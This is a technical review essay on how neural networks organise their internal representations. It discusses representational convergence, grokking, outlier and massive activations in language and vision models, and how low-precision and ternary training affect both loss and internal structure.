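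They give two reasons to doubt that more data is enough. First, new scientific ideas and other material at the frontier of knowledge will always be rare in the data, so fracture could persist where insight is most valuable. Second, the order of learning may matter. A language model is trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time, so it may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse.

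The parity experiments of Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest this isn't inevitable, because learning the simple skills at the same time helped their networks learn the composite skill.

These arguments concern data, and more parameters could have a different effect. In a small network, storing a concept twice takes up room that another feature could use, so merging the copies can lower the loss. A larger network may have room for both copies, so extra capacity could weaken the pressure to merge them. Architecture could also either help or hinder unification. Kumar and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models might keep different functions apart, or might have to learn the same principle again in each expert.

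### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) take a more optimistic view. They propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

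Huh and colleagues compare two networks by giving both the same inputs. For each input, they list the k other inputs whose representations in each network are most similar to its own, as measured by dot products. The alignment score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two lists share. With k = 10, two networks whose lists share three neighbours on average score 0.3. The networks can have different widths because the score depends only on which inputs are close to each other.

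"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the representations of 78 vision models. Models that solved more of a set of test tasks had representations that were more similar to one another, while the representations of weak models varied.

They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it placed near each other matched the images a vision model placed near each other. Language models that aligned better with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data...*, MIT researchers later compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins and found that their representations were converging too.

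Huh and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Another, their capacity hypothesis, is that a larger network can represent a wider range of functions. That range is more likely to include the best solution, and large networks converge on it. Despite its name, this hypothesis differs from the capacity argument, which predicts that large networks give each feature its own place.

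The explanation based on tasks also fits the skull experiment. Drawing one picture is a single task, so it barely constrains how a network organises itself. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they do differ on what happens as the number of tasks grows.

### How much convergence is there?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to the summary in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent alignment may come from growing opportunity for chance correlations rather than from a shared model of the world.

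With some measures, chance alone could make similarity scores rise with network width. Linear CKA, a common alternative to counting neighbours, compares two networks' full tables of dot products between representations. If both networks assign an unrelated random vector of m dimensions to each of n inputs, their score is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.09 at width 100 and 0.8 at width 4,000. The score rises because random vectors in a wide network are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else.

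Counting shared neighbours avoids this problem. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, unrelated networks share about 1% of their neighbours at any width. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a link between performance and similarity only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours. There is therefore good evidence that better models are more similar in which inputs they place closest together, but weaker evidence that their representations have the same overall geometry.

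*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the alignment but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that representations can't converge to the supposed endpoint, because that endpoint is a probability distribution over events in the world, not a representation.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds an older philosophical problem. If a state is active for cows and also for horses seen in poor light, we can't tell from correlations alone whether it represents cows and is sometimes activated by mistake, or represents "cow or badly lit horse". Two networks could share such a state without either having the concept of a cow.

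### Why similar models need not be factored

Suppose the convergence is real and complete. It still wouldn't show that the networks are unified or factored.

Huh and colleagues describe the ideal representation as one whose dot products match how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. For events a and b, the target is

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) )

If two events each have a probability of 1% and occur together 0.1% of the time, ten times the chance rate, the dot product of their vectors should be log 10, or about 2.3. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so a network could match this ideal exactly with each feature on its own neuron or with every feature spread over all the neurons. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the more general point that the Platonic hypothesis is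 about representations converging up to some transformation, and that sparse features are a separate assumption.

Alignment scores also compare the results of a computation, not how the network carried it out. The bred and trained skull networks give each pixel practically the same colour, so at the output layer each pixel would have nearly the same neighbours in both networks, even though their hidden layers compute those colours quite differently. Networks trained on similar data may even learn the same shortcuts and so converge on the same patchwork.

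In its discussion of fractured representations, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes representations that match only on observed data from those that also match under intervention. Changing a weight is an intervention, and it reveals a difference between the two skull networks that their output images do not. Nearest-neighbour scores involve no interventions. We can also infer little from them about single neurons. In the comparisons by Dravid and colleagues, the share of neurons with a match in another model fell as models grew.

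### Belief states that sharpen with training

In the skull experiment, a network performed well despite poor internal organisation. Farrugia-Roberts trained small transformers on a process with three hidden states, and for a while their performance and organisation improved together, with both the loss and the error of a linear probe for the states' probabilities falling.

Suppose each state emits its own letter, A, B or C, 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in the same state. After a single A, an ideal observer who started with no information gives state A a probability of 0.85. A second A raises this to 0.97. If the second letter is B instead, the probabilities of states A, B and C become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

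These three numbers add up to 1, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs for many sequences form a fractal. The probe's reconstruction of this fractal became sharper as training went on.

The task partly explains why the loss and the probe's error fell together. The ideal forecast of the next letter is an average of the forecasts for each state, weighted by the beliefs. With three states and three letters, one can usually recover the beliefs from the forecast, so a network that predicts accurately has most of the information the probe needs. There are only 29,524 possible contexts of up to nine letters, and a network that had memorised the right forecast for each might therefore also do fairly well on the probe test.

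In the run of 100 million steps, the probe's error later rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that this happened because the transformer can't represent the ideal beliefs exactly and is settling on a nearby alternative. In a simple model of this, the ideal is at 0.1 on a line, the alternative is at 0, and the network moves from 1 towards 0. Its squared distance from the ideal falls from 0.81 to zero when the network reaches 0.1, then rises to 0.01 and stays there. The model predicted the levelling off before it appeared, although it doesn't fit the measured curve closely.

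Even when a network's readout improves as its loss falls, the improvement may stop or partly reverse. The experiment trained the network for longer but did not enlarge it. It also did not test localisation, because the probe could use every coordinate of the last layer.

### When should we expect unification?

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn argues that current networks often understand what they model, but in a fragmented way. Freeborn calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis and explains it in a second paper, *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026).

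Networks with enough capacity can fit the same data in many ways, including piece by piece, and can even memorise random labels. Gradient descent usually finds piecemeal solutions before general ones because it makes small adjustments. Once a piecemeal solution fits the training data, the loss provides little or no pressure to replace it.

Freeborn's main example is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers trained a transformer on some of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others, because it had memorised its examples. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

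By then the network used one method for all 144 pairs of numbers on a 12-hour clock, instead of a separate answer for each pair. It treated numbers as rotations, so 10 was a turn of 300 degrees and 5 was a turn of 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

Freeborn identifies two conditions that made this possible. Weight decay kept pushing the network towards simpler solutions after it had fitted the training data, and the task had a simple rule that the architecture could represent. More tentatively, Freeborn suggests that giving each number its own token also helped.

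A larger network may be better able to represent the general rule, but it can also represent more kinds of patchwork, and size alone doesn't favour one over the other.

It is hard to say how far this applies to language models. Freeborn chose modular arithmetic because it is an unusually clear case, and most of language has no rule that simple. But the claim that patchworks are stable assumes that the network has fitted its training data. A language model that sees most of its text only once never reaches that point, so a general rule can still lower its loss. Unification would then be most likely where examples are plentiful and the rule is simple, as in adding small numbers of animals, and least likely in subjects with little data or no simple rule.

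## Outlier activations: concentration that depends on the training recipe

In Freeborn's example, weight decay helped a network find a general rule. It also affects how evenly a language model spreads its activity over the coordinates of its hidden state, which is easier to measure. In 2022, researchers found that language models above about 6 billion parameters had a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Other groups have since trained models of similar size in which the concentration is far weaker, so these outlier dimensions are less clear evidence than they first seemed that growing size concentrates a network's activity.

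### How one large value spoils an 8-bit grid

Engineers noticed outlier dimensions because these dimensions break 8-bit arithmetic. Storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers halves the memory, but allows only whole numbers from −127 to 127. The most common method, absmax quantization, multiplies every number in a list by 127 divided by the largest absolute value, then rounds. Dividing by the same factor restores the original scale.

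Suppose a hidden state contains the values 0.05, 0.30, −0.82 and 1.27. The factor is 127/1.27 = 100, so the grid has steps of 0.01 and all four values survive exactly. If a fifth coordinate has the value 63.5, the factor drops to 2 and the steps grow to 0.5:

| Original value | After rounding, without the outlier | After rounding, with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
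| −0.82 | −0.82 | −1.0 |
| 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.5 |

Giving each token its own scaling factor doesn't solve the problem, because an outlier dimension is large at most tokens. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) instead kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and used 8 bits for the other 99.9% of values. In its tests, a 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision. Plain absmax rounding raised this to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a rounded model half the size. Keeping the outliers in 16 bits brought it back to 12.45.

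### A threshold in size, a smooth curve in loss

Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. In small models, large values appeared in some layers for some inputs. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates.

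The model relied heavily on these outlier dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers jumped from 35% to 75%. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted these shares against perplexity instead of size, both rose smoothly as perplexity fell. The number of outlier dimensions also rose steadily as perplexity fell, but not as size increased. They concluded that size is only one of several factors that affect outliers, alongside the amount and quality of the training data.

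Both plots can be right, because two models of nearly the same size can have quite different losses. Here the 6-billion-parameter model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model came from Meta, so the apparent threshold falls between two models that different organisations trained with different software and data.

### Large models with few outliers

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training settings. They then measured how much accuracy fell on eight language tasks after rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits.

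- Weight decay: accuracy fell by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with 0.001.
- Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient: clipping reduced the damage from rounding.
- Dropout: more dropout led to more damage.
- Number format during training: models trained in fp16 suffered more than models trained in bf16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bf16 spends eight of them on the exponent and fp16 only five, so fp16 covers a narrower range of magnitudes. With fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy fell by 1.73%.

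Before rounding, all these models performed about equally well, except one with extreme dropout. The team then used the best settings to train a 52-billion-parameter model. On three tasks where Meta's OPT-66B lost about 42% of its accuracy, the new model lost 0.01%. Across all eight tasks, the paper's figures range from a loss of 0.26% to a gain of 0.08%. Since this large model kept nearly all its accuracy after rounding, size alone does not cause the damage.

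The study's evidence about the outliers themselves is less direct. A threshold of 6 was too high to pick out outlier dimensions in these models, and the adapted counts Ahmadian and colleagues tried did not clearly track the damage. They did find differences in the activations. In one block they examined, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large after fp16 training as after bf16 training.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measured concentration without a threshold. They computed each coordinate's typical magnitude sⱼ over many inputs, and then the kurtosis of those magnitudes,

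K = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))²

which is 1 when all coordinates are equally active and equals the width when a single coordinate has all the activity. If one coordinate in a thousand is 20 times larger than the others, K is about 82. (The kurtosis that Dravid and colleagues used for a neuron's activations compares one neuron's responses to different inputs, whereas K compares coordinates with each other.)

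He and colleagues suspected that normalisation layers cause the outliers, so they designed a block without them. To keep training stable, the new block shrinks what each layer adds to the hidden state and normalises only the queries and keys in the attention heads. In a 7-billion-parameter model with standard blocks, K averaged more than 600 across layers. With the new blocks, it stayed below 10 and the loss matched that of the standard model.

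Those two models trained on 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The longer test trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 90 billion tokens. The new block's loss was again close to the standard block's, and K was at least ten times lower throughout training.

The 7-billion-parameter runs all used AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser. In models with about 125 million parameters, He and colleagues found that switching from AdamW to another optimiser, SOAP, reduced K from 61 to 5, even with standard blocks. Perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80 at full precision, and from 59.0 to 16.43 after 8-bit rounding.

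Making AdamW less adaptive also suppressed outliers, bringing K below 10 at 7 billion parameters, but it made training much slower. Still, the matched pair of models shows that neither size nor loss determines how concentrated the activations are. The smooth curve that Dettmers and colleagues found probably describes models with broadly similar recipes.

In a longer run in 2025, the Outlier-Safe Pre-Training project trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without extreme outliers, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The project combined the Muon optimiser with a simpler normalisation and an extra learned matrix after the embeddings. Muon alone didn't remove enough of the outliers, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimiser's effect must be separated from that of the architectural changes.

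### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some activations are far larger than those in the outlier dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four such values among the roughly 40,000 in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state covering all tokens of a short text. The largest was about 2,600, while the median activation was 0.2. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

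These massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B had ten outlier dimensions by Dettmers and colleagues' definition, and neither of the two coordinates with massive activations was among them.

Setting the four values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37% and made its perplexity infinite. But replacing them with their averages over other texts changed almost nothing, and perplexity on one text collection stayed at 5.47. The model depends on these values being large, but they contain almost no information about the particular text. They work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input.

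Massive activations also draw attention weight to the tokens where they occur. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, and many heads put most of that total on a token with little meaning, usually the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The sink contributes little to the output, so putting weight on it can shrink the head's output. If 90% of the weight goes to the sink, the other tokens together contribute only a tenth of what they otherwise could.

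*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two phenomena connect. In the models studied, one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, write huge values into a few coordinates. Later layers only add to the hidden state, so these values persist until a block near the end cancels them by adding opposite values. In between, each normalisation layer divides the hidden state by its overall size, which makes the other coordinates negligible. Affected tokens that began with different meanings therefore become nearly identical vectors, which attention heads can easily learn to pick out.

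They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens (200 billion in one case), changing one part of the recipe at a time:

| Recipe | Largest activation | Perplexity | Frequency of attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46% |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 | 45% |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 92 | 10.0 | 42% |
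| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 153 | 10.0 | 61% |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 | 34% |
| Twice as much training data | 1,848 | 9.5 | 63% |

Massive activations can shrink by a factor of 40 without raising perplexity or removing the attention sinks. Doubling the data lowered the loss and halved the largest activation, so lower loss doesn't always come with more concentrated activations.

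The details of the mechanism are not settled. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single input coordinate of the feed-forward block and disputes how widely an earlier explanation applies.

### Are the outliers useful?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outlier dimensions also control the size of the other coordinates. If 999 coordinates have a magnitude of 1 and one has a magnitude of 50, normalisation divides them all by their root mean square, about 1.87, so the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.53. A larger outlier would shrink them further. The network then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, usually close to 1. In one model they examined, the factor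 for the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004, so the outlier had hardly any direct effect on the next computation.

Their experiments with 2-billion-parameter models support this account. Capping activations at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. But adding gates, small learned components that can scale activations directly, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 430 and improved the loss to 1.951. The network seems to need a way to rescale its activations, and it produces fewer outliers when gates provide another way to do this.

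Experiments disagree about DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing by the overall size. It matched the standard recipe in the 7-billion-parameter experiments, but Qiu and colleagues found a much worse loss, 2.216. Their DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at a learning rate about a ninth of the baseline's, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a low rate for both versions. This may explain part of the disagreement, although the models also differed in size and other settings.

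Developers can avoid most outliers, but the training recipes behind many widely used models still produce them. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found outliers in every model it examined, in patterns that varied with architecture. Qiu and colleagues found outlier dimensions in GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models. GPT-OSS has them even though it has a built-in attention sink and no massive activations.

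### Why large values line up with coordinates

Nothing obvious in the architecture would make large values concentrate in individual coordinates of the hidden state (also called the residual stream) instead of spreading across all of them.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined outlier activations in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 coordinates. The kurtosis of a single token's activations was far higher than the value of about 3 expected if features point in random directions. Randomly rotating the activations reduced it to almost exactly 3, which confirmed that the concentration was tied to the original axes.

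They first tested normalisation. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale, so it depends on the choice of axes. They replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. The loss stayed the same, and the outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

Next they tested whether numerical precision explained the outliers. A computer loses small digits when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model, and adjusting its weights to match, barely changed its loss. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the hidden state and the layers that use it. This model learned as well as the original. It had no outliers in its hidden state, but they appeared in the rotated coordinates,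 where the layers did their calculations.

That left the Adam optimiser as the most likely remaining cause. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Plain gradient descent moves directly against the gradient. Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so it moves along the diagonal. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam also moves directly against the gradient. Its path therefore depends on the axes in which the network stores its weights.

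Elhage, Lasenby and Olah only tentatively blamed Adam, because they had not trained a model without it. A later forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports such a test on a model with 12 million parameters. The model developed outliers when trained with Adam, but had no privileged basis (special set of axes) when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *S2D* (2026) cites similar evidence from other experiments, in which kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with gradient descent. The SOAP results are also consistent with Adam being the cause, because SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it updates during training.

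He and colleagues reduced outliers by removing normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues had ruled out as a cause. But the earlier test removed only the part of normalisation that depends on the axes and kept the rescaling. The findings are consistent if rescaling makes large values useful to the network and Adam influences where they appear. He and colleagues also suggest that extreme outliers come from a combination of the two.

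### Vision models and detail in the image

Vision transformers divide an image into small squares, called patches, and compute a hidden state for each. Darcet and colleagues found that some patches in large vision transformers had hidden states of unusually large overall size. Adding extra tokens, called registers, made the maps of patch features much cleaner. They proposed that these tokens collect information about the whole image.

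Sun, Chen and colleagues offer another explanation. They found massive activations in many vision transformers, in fixed coordinates but at patches that varied from image to image. The values of these activations and of the registers did not depend on the image, so both may act as biases, as in language models.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate problem in a vision model with about 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy at classifying whole images improved throughout training, but its accuracy at segmentation (labelling each part of an image) began to fall after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level. At 200,000 steps, a patch's features mostly resembled those of related patches, but by 600,000 steps they also resembled those of many irrelevant ones. The model had registers and the sizes of its hidden states stayed stable, so large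 hidden states were not the cause.

Siméoni and colleagues say the features become less localised, referring to location in the image. A patch's features are localised in this sense if they represent what is at that patch, even if each feature is spread over all 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the current model with an earlier checkpoint that still had good local features. It adds the penalty

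‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where each row of X_S holds the current features of one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds those of the checkpoint. The products contain the similarity of every pair of patches, so the penalty preserves which patches resemble each other. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps, even though the researchers applied the penalty only after a million steps of ordinary training.

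*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, has since used Gram anchoring to prevent the same decline. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the method's effects depend on model size and the choice of checkpoint.

Dravid and colleagues suggest that the penalty explains why shared neurons did not clearly increase with size in the DINOv3 family. This explanation may not hold, because rotating all the features leaves the penalty unchanged, so it does not directly favour any arrangement of features on coordinates. The smaller DINOv3 models also learned by imitating the largest one, which could have affected the comparison.

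### Large values without separate features

Concentrated activity and localised features can each occur without the other. Suppose one of a thousand coordinates always has the value 1,000, while each of the others has a magnitude of about 1 and mixes fifty features. The constant coordinate accounts for 99.9% of the hidden state's squared length but carries no information about the input, and no feature has its own coordinate. Suppose instead that a thousand features each have their own coordinate and are equally strong on average. The features are perfectly localised, but K is 1, its lowest possible value.

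The outliers in language models are closer to the first case. Massive activations are nearly constant, and outlier dimensions seem mainly to rescale the rest. Outlier dimensions may carry some information, since *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links them to a preference for frequent tokens, but such a general preference is very different from representing each feature separately.

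## Networks trained with low-precision weights

Changing the training recipe can remove most outliers from a network's activations. Some developers go further and train networks in which each weight has eight, four or even one bit instead of sixteen. One view is that a low-precision network behaves like a smaller ordinary network. This view predicts losses quite well but doesn't cover what happens inside the network. The other view is that a low-precision network reaches similar answers with a different internal organisation, or with hardly any. The evidence for this view comes mainly from one company's measurements, and most of its conclusions fail when checked.

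### How ternary training works

The best-known design is BitNet b1.58, in which every weight of the main matrices is −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, hence the name. Gradient descent makes tiny changes to weights, and a weight with only three possible values can't change by a tiny amount. BitNet therefore keeps two versions of each weight. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), which builds on the design, describes a training step as follows:

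1. The computer stores a latent weight, which is an ordinary high-precision number, for every connection.
2. In the forward pass, it divides the latent weights of each matrix by their average absolute value, γ, and rounds each result to −1, 0 or 1.
3. It rounds the activations to 8-bit integers, multiplies them by the ternary weights and rescales the result.
4. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient for the ternary weights and applies it to the latent ones, as if there had been no rounding.

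The last step is an approximation. A small change in a latent weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Passing the gradient straight through the rounding step lets the optimizer update the latent weight.

Suppose a matrix has four latent weights: 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.6. Their average absolute value is 0.45. Dividing by it gives 1.78, −0.22, 0.67 and −1.33, and rounding each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 gives 1, 0, 1 and −1. The forward pass multiplies these ternary values by 0.45, so it uses 0.45, 0, 0.45 and −0.45. If each training step then lowers only the third latent weight, by 0.01, its ternary value stays at 1 for eight steps and drops to 0 at the ninth. The latent weight accumulates updates that would each be too small to change the ternary value.

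Running a trained model requires only the ternary weights and the scale of each matrix. In a BitNet model with 2 billion parameters, about 42% of the weights are zero. That share would be 31% if the latent weights were normally distributed, so an unusually large share of the latent weights lies close to zero. More than half of the model's weights are still nonzero, compared with one in a thousand in the sparsest of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers.

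These zeros make ternary networks easier to prune. *Sparse-BitNet* trained ternary and 16-bit models under a rule that at least two of every eight neighbouring weights must be zero. At 0.5 billion parameters, the rule raised perplexity by 0.32 for the ternary model and 1.20 for the 16-bit one. But if 42% of a ternary model's weights are zero without the rule, and the zeros are scattered at random, 92% of groups of eight already satisfy it. The ternary model's advantage may therefore have little to do with how it represents features.

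### Low precision as a smaller size

The view that a low-precision network is like a smaller one comes with a formula. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted it to 465 training runs at precisions between 3 and 16 bits. Most of the models had between 30 million and 220 million parameters, and the largest had about 1.7 billion. The team kept Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law but replaced the parameter count N with an effective count:

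N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/g))

Here P is the number of bits per weight and g is a fitted constant, about 2.67 in these experiments. With four bits, e^(−4/2.67) is about 0.22, so a network with 1 billion parameters counts as one with about 780 million. (This example omits a small offset in the actual fit.) With the paper's other constants, the loss rises by about 0.02. Matching the original loss would take about 1.29 billion 4-bit parameters, which would still use only about a third of the memory of the original 16-bit network.

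The same formula describes rounding the activations and the attention cache, where a transformer keeps information about earlier tokens. If a developer rounds both of these and the weights, the effective parameter count is N multiplied by three such factors.

The fit doesn't prove that low precision literally removes parameters. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues also tried a formula in which low precision reduces the effective amount of training data. On runs held out from the fit, this formula explained 74% of the variance in loss, compared with 82% for the one that reduces effective parameters. A formula that reduced both explained 84%. They chose the parameter formula because it was simple and easy to interpret.

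The effective count also depends on how developers train the network. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, improved the method in two ways. Before rounding, they multiply weights and activations by a fixed rotation, which spreads outliers over many coordinates. In the backward pass, they ignore the gradient for values that rounding changed too much. They trained models with up to 800 million parameters, rounded both weights and activations, and fitted a separate multiplier for each precision:

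| Bits | Formula with g = 2.67, weights only | QuEST, weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

The formula's values for 1 and 2 bits are extrapolations. When both weights and activations are rounded, QuEST's 4-bit networks still keep about 70% of their effective parameters, and its 8-bit networks lose none. The effective-parameter multiplier per bit is highest at 4 bits (0.175, compared with 0.14 at 3 bits and 0.08 at 2), so 4-bit networks make the best use of memory. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues had estimated that 7 to 8 bits was the best precision for a given amount of training compute.

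*1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the formula in a study of larger models, training networks with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and rounding only the weights. It found g ≈ 3.71 when the allowed values were evenly spaced and g ≈ 3.32 when a clustering algorithm chose them to suit the weights, so how much a bit contributes depends on the format.

They concluded that, for a fixed amount of memory, more parameters with fewer bits each are better. The formula guarantees this result, because (1 − e^(−P/g))/P falls as P rises for any value of g. QuEST's separately fitted multipliers don't follow that pattern. A direct comparison of three models that take up about the same memory is better evidence. The models had 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit, and the 1-bit model did best on tasks that require generating text. With g = 3.32,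 and counting the memory for scaling factors, the formula gives effective sizes of about 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion parameters, so it also predicts that the 1-bit model does best.

The formula is also reasonably accurate for ternary networks, considering that it has to be extrapolated to 1.58 bits per weight. *Sparse-BitNet* reports results for 16-bit and ternary models with the same architecture, training data and learning-rate schedule. With 3 billion parameters, the ternary model had a perplexity of 17.70. The 16-bit models had 18.10 with 1.5 billion parameters and 16.03 with 3 billion. By interpolation, the ternary model was about as good as a 16-bit model with 1.7 billion parameters, 57% as many. The same calculation gives 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter ternary model. The formula predicts about 45% for both models.

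Task scores show a similar pattern. Across four of five benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter ternary model averaged 60.2% and the 1.5-billion-parameter 16-bit model averaged 60.4%. On the fifth, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ternary model scored 53% and the 16-bit model scored 60%.

This is good evidence that ternary networks perform like networks with roughly half as many parameters. But the formula, like the scaling law it modifies, describes only losses and is based on no assumptions about internal structure. A ternary network could match the loss of a smaller 16-bit network and still represent its features quite differently, much as the two skull networks differed internally.

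### A report that structure dissolves

In April 2026 the company Divinci AI argued for the second view in *When the Circuit Dissolves*. The paper measures spectral concentration in feed-forward weight matrices using the top-64 share, which is the sum of the 64 largest squared singular values divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

In four 16-bit models (Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and Ministral-3B), the share was between 0.82 and 0.87. It was 0.111 in the 2-billion-parameter BitNet and 0.093 in Bonsai 8B, a 1-bit model. Divinci AI later added three very large models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, with shares between 0.065 and 0.108. It described the weights of BitNet and Bonsai as "statistically indistinguishable from random" by this measure and concluded that such networks lose the structure of 16-bit models but still answer questions correctly.

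The fitted scaling laws do not assume that large networks converge on structured representations, although the post says that every scaling-law paper its author has read makes this assumption.

The post also reports a missing "circuit", by which it means a division into several stages of processing. Divinci AI compared activations across layers and found three or four stages in most of the 16-bit models it examined, but only one in Bonsai. A circuit in the usual sense could exist with or without such stages. The company had not yet measured the stages in BitNet, so this claim is based on a single low-precision model.

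### How flat is a random matrix?

The claim that the weights look random depends on a comparison with a matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If such a matrix is large and has p rows and q columns (p no larger than q), its singular values fall between σ(√q − √p) and σ(√q + √p), and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution within that range.

The squared singular values average σ²q, and the largest is close to σ²(√q + √p)². The top-64 share of a random matrix is therefore at most about

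(64/p)(1 + √(p/q))²

For BitNet's feed-forward matrices, which measure 2,560 by 6,912, this gives 0.065. The other 63 values are slightly smaller than the largest, and taking this into account lowers the share to 0.061. The same calculation works for other shapes:

| Model | Shape of the matrix | Share if random | Share reported by Divinci AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet 2B | 2,560 × 6,912 | 0.061 | 0.111 |
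| Bonsai 8B | 4,096 × 12,288 | 0.037 | 0.093 |
| Kimi-K2, one expert | 2,048 × 7,168 | 0.069 | 0.094 |

Divinci AI used a baseline of 0.09 for all its models and attributed it to a matrix with 128 columns. Such a matrix can't have that baseline, because it has only 128 singular values, and the largest 64 account for more than half of the total. A baseline of 0.09 would fit a matrix whose shorter side is about 1,600.

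Compared with the correct baselines, the company's own numbers show that the low-precision weights are not random. The share is 1.8 times the random value for BitNet and 2.5 times for Bonsai. Even BitNet's lowest layer, at 0.079, is clearly above the random value. The share barely varies between random matrices this large, so chance can't explain these differences.
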